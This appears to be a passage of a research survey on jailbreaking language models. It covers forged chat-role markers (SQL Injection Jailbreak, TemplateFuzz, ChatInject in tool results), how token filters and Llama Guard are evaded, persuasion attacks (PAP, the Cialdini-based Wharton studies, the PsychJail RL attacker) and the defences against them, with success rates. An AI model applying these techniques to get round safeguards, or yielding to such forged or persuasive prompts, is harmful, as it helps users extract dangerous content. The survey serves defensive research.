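| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 97.9% | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.1% | 99.6% | 4.76 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.0% | 97.3% | 4.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 100% | 4.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 82% | 3.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 70% | 3.18 |
| Doubao-pro | 0% | 94% | 4.50 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 0% | 92% | 4.10 |

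The success rates on the open models were still between 92.9% and 98.5% under a stricter count, in which GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded. Mistral's result is weak evidence that the attack works, however, because the model rarely refused anything even without it.

The low average harm scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini understate how harmful their answers were when they didn't refuse, because each refusal counts as a 1. GPT-4 refused 30% of the time and averaged 3.18, which implies an average of about 4.1 for the answers it did give. The same calculation gives about 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models' answers were somewhat milder than GPT-3.5's, but many must have contained actual harmful content.

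SIJ's clearest advantage is speed. It took 11 seconds on average to build a prompt for Llama-2, while GCG took almost 20 minutes and succeeded on 23% of requests. ReNeLLM, which hides a reworded request inside a harmless-looking task, had slightly higher success rates than SIJ, at 91% on Llama-2 and 100% on Llama-3.1. It forges no markers, so near-perfect scores on these small models are evidently possible without injection.

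Zhao's group had to guess the assistant prefix for the closed models. Microsoft's documentation gives one for GPT-3.5. With an exact copy of it, SIJ succeeded only 10% of the time on GPT-3.5, less often than the plain requests, and never on GPT-4o-mini. The group suspected a filter and altered the copy slightly, and the rates rose to 100% on GPT-3.5 and 82% on GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-4, SIJ succeeded 70% of the time with either version. ByteDance had published no prefix for its Doubao models, so the group used the one from DeepSeek's open model, an ordinary word followed by a colon.

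A misspelt role marker can apparently work better than the correct one, because it gets past a filter and still resembles a marker closely enough for the model to respond to it. In SQL, a misspelt comment mark only causes an error, because the database follows a fixed grammar.

### Do the forged markers matter, or only the agreeing words?

If SIJ works as its name implies, it should need the forged markers. It may instead work mostly by having the model continue from words of agreement, as GCG does, in which case the markers would add little.

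Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and reran the attack on 50 requests. The full prompt had a 100% success rate on each of the five open models. Removing the pattern control lowered the success rate by an average of 6.8 percentage points, and removing the agreeing opening lowered it by 36.8. Removing the trigger alone lowered it by 5.6 points, but removing both the trigger and the opening lowered it by 60, based on the figures for each model (the paper's text gives 61.6).

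These averages combine very different results across models. The attack's success rate on Mistral stayed at 100% whichever component the researchers removed. On Llama-2, the hardest target, it fell to 72% without the pattern control and to zero without the opening.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the agreeing words from that of the forged markers, despite the wide margin that seems to favour the words, because the opening contains both. Removing the pattern control leaves the opening's markers in place, while removing the opening takes out most of the forged markers along with the agreement. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded 90.7% of the time when the researchers scattered the markers through the opening at random and 91.0% when they spaced them regularly, which casts doubt on the idea that the model follows a precise pattern.

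A cleaner test would keep the opening and remove every marker. Zhu and colleagues came close to this when they replaced each special token in their prompts with a random ordinary one. Success dropped from 62.0% to 28.6%, about the rate for plain requests, so the markers seem to account for nearly all of their attack's added success. This test may err in the other direction by overstating the markers' effect. Their prompts split the opening into single words, and a model may no longer recognise it when random tokens separate them.

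*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates altered chat templates and keeps the ones that weaken refusals. The attacker runs an open model and edits its template directly, which requires far more control than SIJ assumes. This is more like rewriting the library's search program than typing into its search box. However, direct editing lets the researchers change one element at a time.

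Llama-2-7B refused every request under its normal template. Changing only the delimiters between turns got 55.2% of requests through, and changing only the cue that starts the answer, for instance by adding an agreeing phrase, got 55.6% through. Each of these two figures is for the best template found in 100 rounds of search. With all five kinds of change allowed, including hostile system messages and invented conversation history, the best template got 95.6% through.

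Disrupting the chat format and writing the model's agreement for it each seem able to weaken refusals, and they work better together. The chat-format markers probably matter more than the ablation in the SIJ paper suggests and less than the one in MetaBreak suggests.

Across twelve open models, Shen and colleagues' best single template succeeded on 90.5% of requests. Their abstract reports 98.2%, which counts a request as a success if any of the five best templates works. They could not edit the templates of commercial models, so they pasted altered ones into the prompt, as an attacker using SIJ would. A single template then succeeded on 40% of requests to Qwen-Plus, 51% to DeepSeek-Chat, 55% to GPT-4, 69% to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100% to DeepSeek-Reasoner. With five templates, every rate was at least 80%. These figures cover a broader kind of forgery than SIJ, since the pasted text could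 also include false system messages and history.

### Forged turns in tool results

The comparison with SQL fits prompt injection better than jailbreaking. In the library example, the visitor was only meant to supply a name, so the database should not have run any of that text as a command. A chat model's user, however, is meant to give instructions. SIJ's forged text makes the model appear to have started the answer, but the user still makes the harmful request openly, in their own turn.

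Tool results rank below both the system prompt and the user, and are much closer to an author's name in a library's SQL command. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) exploited this ranking by hiding malicious instructions in tool results and wrapping them in forged system and user turns, so that the lowest-ranked text appeared to come from a higher-ranked source.

Across six open models, this technique raised the average success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, which tests agents on multi-step tasks, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool. An invented conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree on the malicious action succeeded 52.33% of the time on InjecAgent.

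The attack's success rate depends on the target's chat template. On InjecAgent, it rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, whose template has clear role markers, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, which uses only a light separator between turns. Attackers can also use another model's template. Qwen-3's markers raised the success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% on GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although neither OpenAI nor Google publishes its format. Chang and colleagues found that another model's template worked better the more it resembled the target's.

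### Can a chat model have a parameterised query?

Many chat templates build their markers from reserved tokens, which appear in training only at the boundaries between turns. If a user types the characters of such a marker, the application can either convert them into the reserved token, which makes the forged marker identical to a real one, or split them into ordinary tokens, as it would any other text. The logs would look the same either way. Splitting the characters closely resembles using a parameterised query, because user text can then never contain a genuine marker.

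In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (September 2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues measured how much protection this gives. They put forged turns in tool results from InjecAgent, with 400 cases for each type of attack, and compared reserved tokens with the same characters split up. Splitting also lengthens the input, so they added a control that kept the reserved tokens and split some ordinary words elsewhere to match the length. The extra length made almost no difference.

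The table shows success rates for attacks that try to make the agent call a harmful tool. In the second and last columns, markers in their usual spelling are split. In the last column, the attacker can also try 115 to 133 other spellings and use the best one on new cases.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters, split | Split, best other spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
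| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

Splitting removed most of the attack's effect on the first three models. For these models, the gap was 39 to 66 points after adjusting for length and including data-theft attacks. On Qwen3-8B, the gap was only 8 points for harmful tool calls and almost zero for data theft.

Qwen3-8B seems to recognise the forged turn by reading it. Capitalising one letter in the split markers cut the attack's success by 39 points on this model, but had much less effect on the others. The model also writes out its reasoning before it acts, which helped the attacker in this case. When Zhan and colleagues switched the reasoning off, the split attack's success fell from 75% to 36%, and the gap widened to 50 points. An earlier study had found no effect from splitting on Qwen3-8B, but it measured the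 probability of the attacker's tool call, which was already too close to 100% for an effect to show.

The results in the last column are bad for defenders, and they stem from how a model represents tokens. Before doing anything else, the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and some ordinary tokens have vectors close to those of reserved ones. On Llama-3.1, replacing the reserved marker's vector with that of its nearest ordinary neighbour did not weaken the attack, which still had a 98.4% success rate. On three of the four models, the best alternative spelling used such a neighbour in place of each marker.

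Zhu and colleagues had already found the same weakness in jailbreaks. When they simulated a filter that deletes all special tokens, their attack's success rate fell to 26.4%, no better than that of plain requests. When they substituted the nearest ordinary tokens, it returned to about its unfiltered level. The substitutes have to be close matches. On Phi-4, using substitutes that were 77% similar instead of 83% lowered the success rate by 34 points. Finding them also requires the model's token vectors, which are not available for closed models.

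A chat model can have only part of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database. The tokeniser can always keep genuine markers out of user text. But a database fixes the structure of a command before it handles the data, and a language model has no such step. Reserved and ordinary tokens pass through the same network, which has only learned to give some of them more weight than others.

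Researchers have proposed stronger ways to separate instructions from data. Zhan and colleagues mention designs that give the two different vectors or entirely different sets of tokens, and systems that keep untrusted data away from the decisions about what an agent does next. The last approach is most similar to the database's solution. It could protect a user from a malicious web page, but it would not stop a user who wants a harmful answer, because that user's text is the instruction.

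### Defences

#### Filtering tokens

Splitting or deleting reserved tokens takes little effort and defeats the simplest forgeries, but many systems do it incompletely or not at all. A common software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has an option to split reserved tokens, but it covers only those that a model's settings declare as special. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found that in 255 of them, the option misses the tokens that surround tool calls and tool output. Forgeries built from those tokens alone had success rates 9 to 20 points higher when the tokens stayed whole.

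In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that two chatbot platforms, Poe and HuggingChat, passed users' special tokens straight to the model. On Poe, their attack succeeded on 94.1% of requests to Llama-3.1-405B, compared with 13.6% for plain requests.

Some interfaces make forgery unnecessary. The programming interfaces for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 let developers submit earlier messages labelled as the assistant's, and the provider's own software then adds the genuine markers. Through this route, the attack succeeded on 55.5% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 59.1% to Claude Opus 4. No filter on user text can catch that. (The plain requests already succeeded about 23% of the time on both, partly because the test set includes mild items such as drafting a lease.)

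Filters that look for exact strings are also easy to evade, as the altered marker on GPT-3.5 showed. Chang and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the characters in their forged templates, and the attack still worked better than plain-text injection on all three models they tried. Markers can also help an attacker get past a safeguard classifier. Zhu's group inserted forged user markers inside sensitive words, so that the smaller screening model failed to recognise the words but the larger target model could still piece them together. This reduced the share of their prompts that Llama Guard flagged from 80% to 19%.

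#### Breaking the pattern

Zhao and colleagues tested a defence aimed at SIJ. They began with Self-Reminder, an existing method that adds a request to behave responsibly to the system prompt and again after the user's text. The second reminder interferes with the forgery by separating the fake answer from the real assistant prefix. SIJ's success rate fell to 0% on Llama-2, 4% on Llama-3.1 and 10% on DeepSeek, but stayed at 72% on Vicuna and 98% on Mistral.

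An attacker can get around this by first asking the model to repeat the text that follows the prompt, then adding the leaked reminder to the pattern. With that change, SIJ's success rate returned to between 86% and 100% on all five models. The team's defense, Self-Reminder-Key, puts five random tokens after the reminder and changes them at every turn, so the attacker cannot prepare for them.

With the key in place, the attack's success rate fell to 0% on Llama-2 and 2% on Llama-3.1, but remained at 92% on DeepSeek and 100% on Vicuna and Mistral. Zhao's group attributes this to weaker safety training in the last three models. That is probably right, though Vicuna and DeepSeek refuse nearly all harmful requests when asked plainly. They seem to stop refusing once the prompt contains a long opening that agrees to the request, whether or not the forgery is convincing, and a defence that only exposes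 the forgery still depends on the model to refuse.

Prompt-based defences did no better against forged tool results. Chang and colleagues tried repeating the user's instruction, marking off the tool output and warning the model in advance, but their attacks still succeeded more often than plain injection did against an undefended agent. Separate detectors lowered the success rate, but they deleted the whole tool result whenever they flagged something, so the agent often couldn't finish its task.

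#### Training on roles

Developers can also train a model to respect the boundaries between roles, for example by rewarding it for ignoring instructions inside tool output. But this training can make the model rely more on the role markers that attackers forge. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that each model gave more weight to reserved markers after tuning. They think this happens because a marker that appears only at real turn boundaries becomes a dependable sign that a new instruction follows. If so, role training is safest when developers also strictly control which tokens can reach the model, including ordinary tokens that lie close to the markers.

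Shen and colleagues suggest training on many different templates so that a model's refusals do not depend on one exact format, but they have not tested this. Such training might help the model keep refusing when the template is damaged. It might also lead the model to accept more kinds of forged role markers, because it would have learned to accept many kinds of real ones.

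## How does persuasion get a model to comply?

In a persuasion attack, the user makes the request in their own turn, in ordinary English, and adds something that might win over a person, such as a reason, a respected name or a plea. Unlike a forged role marker, this doesn't make the text look as if someone else wrote it. Ordinary users discovered the technique themselves. In the "grandma exploit", which someone shared on Reddit, an emotional appeal got a chatbot to give dangerous instructions.

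Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, turned persuasion into an automated attack. They argued that earlier jailbreaks treated a model as either an algorithm to confuse or a machine that follows orders, and that researchers had neglected attempts to persuade it as a user would persuade a person. They call a harmful request rewritten to persuade the model a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP).

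### Forty techniques and a model to apply them

The attack starts from a list of 40 persuasion techniques, which the researchers drew from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They say the techniques fall into 13 strategies, though their table has 15 headings. The credibility strategy, for example, covers expert endorsements, authority endorsements and testimonials from non-experts. The commitment strategy includes the foot-in-the-door technique, where the persuader starts with a small request and works up to larger ones. The researchers class 31 of the techniques as ethical and nine, including threats, false promises and rumours, as unethical.

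Each entry has a name, a definition and an example that uses the technique to persuade someone to stop smoking. The example for logical appeal lists the diseases that smoking causes and the benefits of quitting. The same techniques can be applied to harmful requests. For example, a user who wants lock-picking instructions might make a logical appeal by arguing that people can't choose a good lock without knowing how bad ones fail. The user might also mention a police force that recommends learning how locks fail (authority endorsement) or pose as a locksmith (misrepresentation).

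Safety-trained models often refuse to write such prompts, so Zeng's group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do it. They found one prompt that got GPT-4 to rewrite a single harmful request, and used it to collect three PAPs for each technique, 120 in all. Each training example consisted of the plain request, the name of a technique and the PAP. The fine-tuned model could then rewrite requests on other subjects. The researchers checked its output and found that 92.9% of the prompts applied the intended technique, and fewer than 10% overlapped with other methods such as fictional scenes.

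GPT-4 also served as the judge. It compared each answer with the plain request and rated the answer's harm from 1 to 5, using the developer's usage policies and a scoring guide. Only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, so a harmful but vague answer counted as a failure. This standard is much stricter than the main test of SQL Injection Jailbreak, which checked for refusal phrases.

### The scan of GPT-3.5

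In the first experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried every technique on GPT-3.5. They took 14 risk categories from OpenAI's usage policies and had GPT-4 write three harmful requests for each, for a total of 42. The fine-tuned model then wrote 20 PAPs for each pairing of a request with a technique, or 33,600 prompts in all. Success rates in this experiment are per prompt, so a technique scores 50% in a category if half of its 60 prompts worked.

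GPT-3.5 blocked all the plain requests, but at least some persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) succeeded in each category. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the strongest techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats were among the weaker ones. Requests about fraud and illegal activity were the easiest to get through, while those about hate, harassment and violence were harder. Zeng's group suggest that developers had clearer guidelines for training models against toxic language than against fraud, which can be subtle.

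The best technique also depended on the request. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions worked better for campaigning than for legal advice. The researchers conclude that a developer can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. That seems right, although each category contained only three requests, too few to say much about how well a particular technique works in a particular category. Legal advice and campaign material are also mild targets, since OpenAI restricted them as uses of its product and the information itself is seldom dangerous.

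### The repeated probe

In the second experiment, which allowed many more attempts per request, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a new rewriting model on 230 of the PAPs that had worked in the scan, spread evenly over categories and techniques. They then attacked five models with 50 requests from AdvBench. For each request, the program tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the judge gave a 5. One trial was a run through all 40 techniques, and the program stopped after ten unsuccessful trials, or 400 prompts.

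Within ten trials, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B, 94% to GPT-3.5 and 92% to GPT-4. Even a low chance of success per prompt could produce these rates. Within three trials, the rates were 68%, 86% and 88%, respectively. PAIR, in which a second model revises its prompts after each refusal, had a similar number of prompts to the three-trial version and succeeded on 30%, 42% and 54% of requests.

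Claude 1 and Claude 2 complied with none of the 50 requests in three trials. Zeng's group wondered whether Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training was responsible, but could not test this.

They also reported that GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5, and suggested that a more capable model is easier to persuade because it understands persuasion better. The evidence for this is thin, since GPT-4 had complied with only one more of the 50 requests than GPT-3.5 after three trials, and with one fewer after ten.

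The paper presents persuasion as a risk from everyday users, but few of them have a fine-tuned rewriting model or the patience to send 400 prompts. Zeng and colleagues partly concede this in their discussion of ethics, where they write that persuasion is hard for most people and rate the risk of a widespread attack as relatively low.

### Why HarmBench got much lower rates

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, retested PAP along with 17 other attack methods on their own set of requests. They included the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Zeng's group had attacked, but got very different results.

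| Model | Zeng and colleagues, 3 trials | Zeng and colleagues, 10 trials | HarmBench, PAP | HarmBench, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68% | 92% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 16.8% | about 21% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | not reported | 1.0% | about 2% |

Much of the gap comes from how the two groups counted successes. Zeng's group counted a request as broken if any of up to 400 prompts worked. Mazeika's group used only the five techniques that had looked best in the scan of GPT-3.5 and averaged the results over all the prompts. If one of the five rewrites of a request worked, that request scored 20%, whereas Zeng's method would have scored it 100%. Rates of 15% to 17% per prompt are therefore compatible with rates above 90% when each request gets hundreds of prompts.

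Plain requests did better than persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) on the GPT models in HarmBench. The counting method can't explain this, because both figures are per-prompt averages from the same judge. Across all the models in the study, PAPs averaged 16.6% and plain requests about 25%. The mix of requests doesn't explain it either. HarmBench includes 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 that come with background material, but on the 200 standard requests, which resemble AdvBench, GPT-4 complied with 10.8% of PAPs and 10.0% of plain requests, while GPT-3.5 complied with 10.8% of PAPs and 16.5% of plain requests.

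The rewriting model is a more likely cause. Zeng's group had withheld their rewriting model to prevent misuse, so Mazeika and colleagues used Mixtral, a general-purpose open model, to write the PAPs. Mixtral's versions may have been less convincing. They may also have softened the requests so much that even a cooperative answer didn't provide what the plain request had asked for, and the judge would have marked such an answer as a failure.

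A later retest supports this finding. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran PAP and three other single-turn attacks against four small open models, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and then sent the resulting prompts to ten other models. The PAP prompts succeeded 69.9% of the time, the highest rate of the four attacks. TAP, which explores several variants of a prompt at once, succeeded 52.4% of the time, and the plain requests 18.4%.

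These are also rates per prompt, so more attempts on the final targets don't explain them. But the prompts came from attacks on other models, so an attacker could drop the ones that failed, and the judge was again different. PAP's success rate seems to depend heavily on how well the rewriting model works and how many failures the attacker can discard first.

### Experiments with matched controls

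A PAP differs from the plain request in length, tone and detail as well as in persuasion, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. To address this, a project at the Wharton business school wrote pairs of prompts that are meant to be alike except that one applies a principle of persuasion. The project's members include the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* popularised the seven principles they tested.

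In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on two requests that it often refused, one to insult the user mildly and one for instructions for making a restricted substance. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control. For example, in the pair that tested authority, both prompts mentioned someone who had promised that the model would help. This person knew nothing about AI in the control and was a famous AI developer in the persuasive version. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

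The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), is more informative about current models. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They dropped the insult request and asked only how to make six regulated chemicals, each from a different category. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six chemicals, seven principles and two versions of each prompt, or 126,000 in total. A language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

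Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion, compared with a rise from 33.4% to 72.1% in the first study. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The table gives the rates by principle, but for the first study it covers only the insult request.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Chemicals, control | Chemicals, persuasion |
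|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

Commitment had the largest effect on the newer models, and liking and reciprocity had the smallest. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a general ranking, because the effects varied a lot with the wording of each prompt. For example, a scarcity prompt telling GPT-4o mini that it had only 60 seconds to help raised its compliance by 72 points, while one in the second study signaling that a system was about to shut down raised compliance by 9 points.

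The researchers first tried every candidate chemical without persuasion, then chose six for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The 35.3% baseline is therefore not typical of how often these models help with dangerous chemistry. The selection was sensible, since persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100%, and an effect is hard to detect when a model nearly always refuses. But the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests, and the study doesn't show that persuasion would get a model to comply with a request it otherwise refuses every time.

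The smaller effect in the second study does not prove that reasoning protects a model, because the requests changed along with the models. Meincke's group do think that the newer models are more resistant. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes noted that the user was trying to persuade them, for instance with flattery, but they were often persuaded anyway.

### Persuasion learned by reinforcement

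The Wharton prompts were fixed in advance, and Zeng's program started a new conversation after every failure. A human persuader would watch how the other person reacts and adjust. In *PsychJail* (August 2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to do this over conversations of up to five turns.

The idea comes from the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory in consumer research which holds that a tactic works less well once the person it is aimed at recognises it as a tactic. At each turn, the attacking model writes an analysis of whether the target model recognised the last attempt as persuasion, the name of a technique chosen from the same 40 as PAP, and a message. Only the message goes to the target model.

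The attacker began as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Feng's group first trained it to imitate 5,686 conversations by a far larger model without safety training. They deliberately kept the failed attacks in this set, so that the attacker would learn the format without learning to prefer any technique. Reinforcement learning then taught it what works. If a judge gives the target's answer at turn $t$ a harm score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward is

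$$\max_{1 \le t \le 5} \frac{s_t}{t}$$

An answer that scores 0.9 gives the attacker a reward of 0.9 on the first turn but only 0.3 on the third, so the attacker learns to succeed early. The attacker gets no such reward if any of its five turns doesn't follow the three-part format.

PsychJail succeeded on an average of 87.3% of requests to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Success ranged from 80.5% on Gemma-2-9B to 94.6% on Mistral-7B. In each case, the attacker had trained against the model it was attacking. Attackers averaged between 57.2% and 84.6% on models they hadn't trained against. The attacker trained against Mistral-7B, the easiest target, had the lowest average.

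It is harder to say how much of this success is due to persuasion. TROJail, an earlier attack that also uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations but has no list of techniques, reached 86.2% in the same tests, only about one point less. As evidence, Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which they removed parts of their own system. When they stopped requiring the analysis at every turn, success on one model fell from 93.0% to 87.7%. But the analysis only has to be present and correctly formatted, so an attacker could meet the requirement without any insight into the target. They did not test the system without the persuasion techniques.

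The conversations were also short, partly because the reward favors short ones. Between 63% and 71% of all requests to each model succeeded on the first turn, before the attacker had seen a reply. PsychJail is therefore weak evidence about persuasion over many turns, though it is better evidence that a small model can learn to write a good opening message.

### Do different models respond to different techniques?

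Feng and colleagues recorded which technique the attacker was using when each target model complied. Logical appeal and storytelling together accounted for most of the successes on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a logical appeal succeeded in 53% of the turns where the attacker tried it on a request that hadn't yet succeeded, and storytelling in 38%. An appeal to shared values succeeded in 2%, and simple affirmation never did. On Gemma, almost all the successes came from storytelling. Techniques based on commitment or relationships made a noticeable difference only on Mistral, where they still accounted for just 7.8% of the successes.

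The researchers conjecture that the four models have psychological profiles, with Llama as a "rationalist" and Mistral as "broadly persuadable". The attacker chose its own techniques and never tried 13 of the 40. It also tended to use its preferred techniques first, so the later ones were tried on harder requests.

Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, avoided that problem by trying every principle on every request. They had a model without safety training rewrite all 520 AdvBench requests according to each of Cialdini's seven principles, then sent the rewrites to six open models. Scarcity was the most effective overall, followed by social proof. Authority was the most effective on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective on Llama 3. Reciprocity was the least effective on the other five models, which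 is consistent with its small effect in both Wharton studies.

The paper reports that persuasion improved success rates by 56% to 97%, but it calculates these figures by dividing each increase by the new, higher rate. On Llama 2, for example, success rose from 1.5% to 27.7%, a gain of 26 percentage points that the paper lists as 94%. Across the six models, the gains ranged from 26 to 52 percentage points.

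They also come from counting a request as broken if any of its seven rewrites worked, while the plain request had one chance. PAP's logical appeal, tested for comparison, did about as well as the seven principles together. It was ahead on four of the six models, with rates between 31% and 73%. Logical appeal has the most consistent record of any technique across this comparison, PsychJail's results and the original scan.

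### Social pressure or changed context?

Researchers disagree about why persuasion works on models. Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour "parahuman". They suggest that models learn to yield to social pressure from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat family more kindly than strangers. Human raters then reinforce the pattern by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. Zeng's group similarly point to the amount of persuasive writing in training data.

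The other explanation is that persuasive wording changes what the request appears to be. A user who claims to be a locksmith gives the model a reason to treat the answer as harmless. If the model then answers, it may have accepted a false claim, as a locksmith's supplier might, without any effect from social pressure.

The Wharton results give some evidence for this second view. The control prompts were meant to contain no persuasion, but with the same models and the same chemicals, average compliance ranged from 19% for the liking control to 57% for the social-proof control. That 38-point difference is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles. In the published example, the social-proof control already says that university courses commonly discuss the subject. Background details about who is asking and why seem to matter at least as much as persuasion in Cialdini's sense.

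Some of the pairs also change more than the social cue. In the commitment example, the persuasive version adds an exchange in which the model answers a related but easier question. People who have agreed once may feel they should be consistent, but there is a simpler explanation for a language model's continued compliance: the conversation now contains a compliant answer to continue from, as in many-shot and gradual attacks. In the unity example, either a sister or an unknown woman asks a student the question. The question is more suspicious coming from a stranger, so this pair changes the apparent risk along with the relationship.

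Liking and reciprocity come closest to pure social pressure, because praise for the model's explanations and the effort behind a set of notes have almost no bearing on whether an answer would be harmful. Each raised compliance by 7 points. So social cues seem to have a modest effect of their own on these models.

Rewriting attacks can change what is being requested. One PAP printed by Zeng and colleagues asks for a high-level account of the science instead of instructions. Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, saw this happen gradually. They fine-tuned a model on five of PAP's techniques and had it revise its prompts over several rounds. By the fourth round, it succeeded on 68% to 90% of requests, depending on the target. They stopped there because the prompts were drifting from the original intent and drawing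 irrelevant answers. They also counted any answer without refusal phrases as a success, so an irrelevant answer could pass. Zeng's stricter judge should catch most such cases.

Feng's group propose a cleaner experiment, in which researchers would pause conversations at comparable points and assign the next technique at random. This would show which techniques work but would not fully separate the two explanations, because any social cue in a prompt is also part of its context. It may be more useful to ask whether the added words are relevant to the harm an answer could do. A model can ignore flattery without becoming less helpful, but if it ignores every stated purpose, it will refuse people with legitimate reasons for asking, such as locksmiths.

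### Defences

Several defences against jailbreaks rely on the attack being fragile or unreadable, and PAPs are neither. One type of filter measures perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 15,900 for GCG's prompts and 24 for their persuasive ones, so a filter that catches GCG's prompts would let the persuasive ones through.

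Zeng and colleagues tested the PAPs from their ten-trial probe against ten other defences. The table shows a selection. The last column is GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, with the defence in place.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Drop random tokens and compare the answers | 82% | 84% | 80% | not reported |
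| Rephrase the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Break words into smaller tokens | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt about resisting persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a fine-tuned model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Dropping or altering random parts of the prompt hardly helped, because an argument still works after losing a few words, unlike a computed suffix, which fails when a few of its characters change. Rephrasing the prompt helped more, even though a faithful rephrasing keeps the argument.

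One defence is to have a second model summarise the prompt, which removes the persuasive argument. It passes only the core request to the target model, which usually recognises the request as harmful and refuses. For the strongest version, Zeng's group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as the summariser on persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) paired with the plain requests behind them. They added harmless prompts to the training data so that it wouldn't infer bad intentions where there were none. This summariser cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 2%.

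Summarizing also reduced helpfulness from 8.97 to 6.65, presumably because a summary discards details that ordinary users need. A developer could avoid much of this by using the summary only to decide whether to block a request, and giving the model the full text if it passes. Users with legitimate reasons could still be blocked, because a summary that removes a false claim to be a locksmith also removes a true one.

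The system prompt had much smaller drawbacks. This single sentence tells the model that it is helpful, is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. It also reduced PAIR's success on GPT-4 from 54% to 14%, and GCG's on GPT-3.5 from 86% to zero. Zeng and colleagues think this hints that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, and that even a gibberish suffix may act on a model as a persuasive message. A simpler explanation is that the sentence generally reminds the model to behave well. Self-Reminder, which doesn't mention persuasion, had a similar effect on some models when Zhao and colleagues tried it against forged answers.

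In the work with those forged answers, an attacker who knew about the reminder could get around it just by asking the model to repeat it. Zeng's group tested prompts that their program had written for undefended models. An attacker who knew that a model was defended by a summary or a system prompt would write different ones, perhaps with a harmful request that sounds innocent even in summary.

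## Why does safety training leave these openings?

Safety training gets a model to refuse most harmful requests that are stated plainly, but the model may still answer when the user puts the request in a cipher or a story, or appeals to authority. Researchers first attributed this to how developers train models, and later to what happens inside a model when it refuses.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

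In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two failure modes that later papers still use. *Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would conflict with the first two goals. *Mismatched generalisation* arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may learn to follow instructions in a format where it has never seen a refusal.

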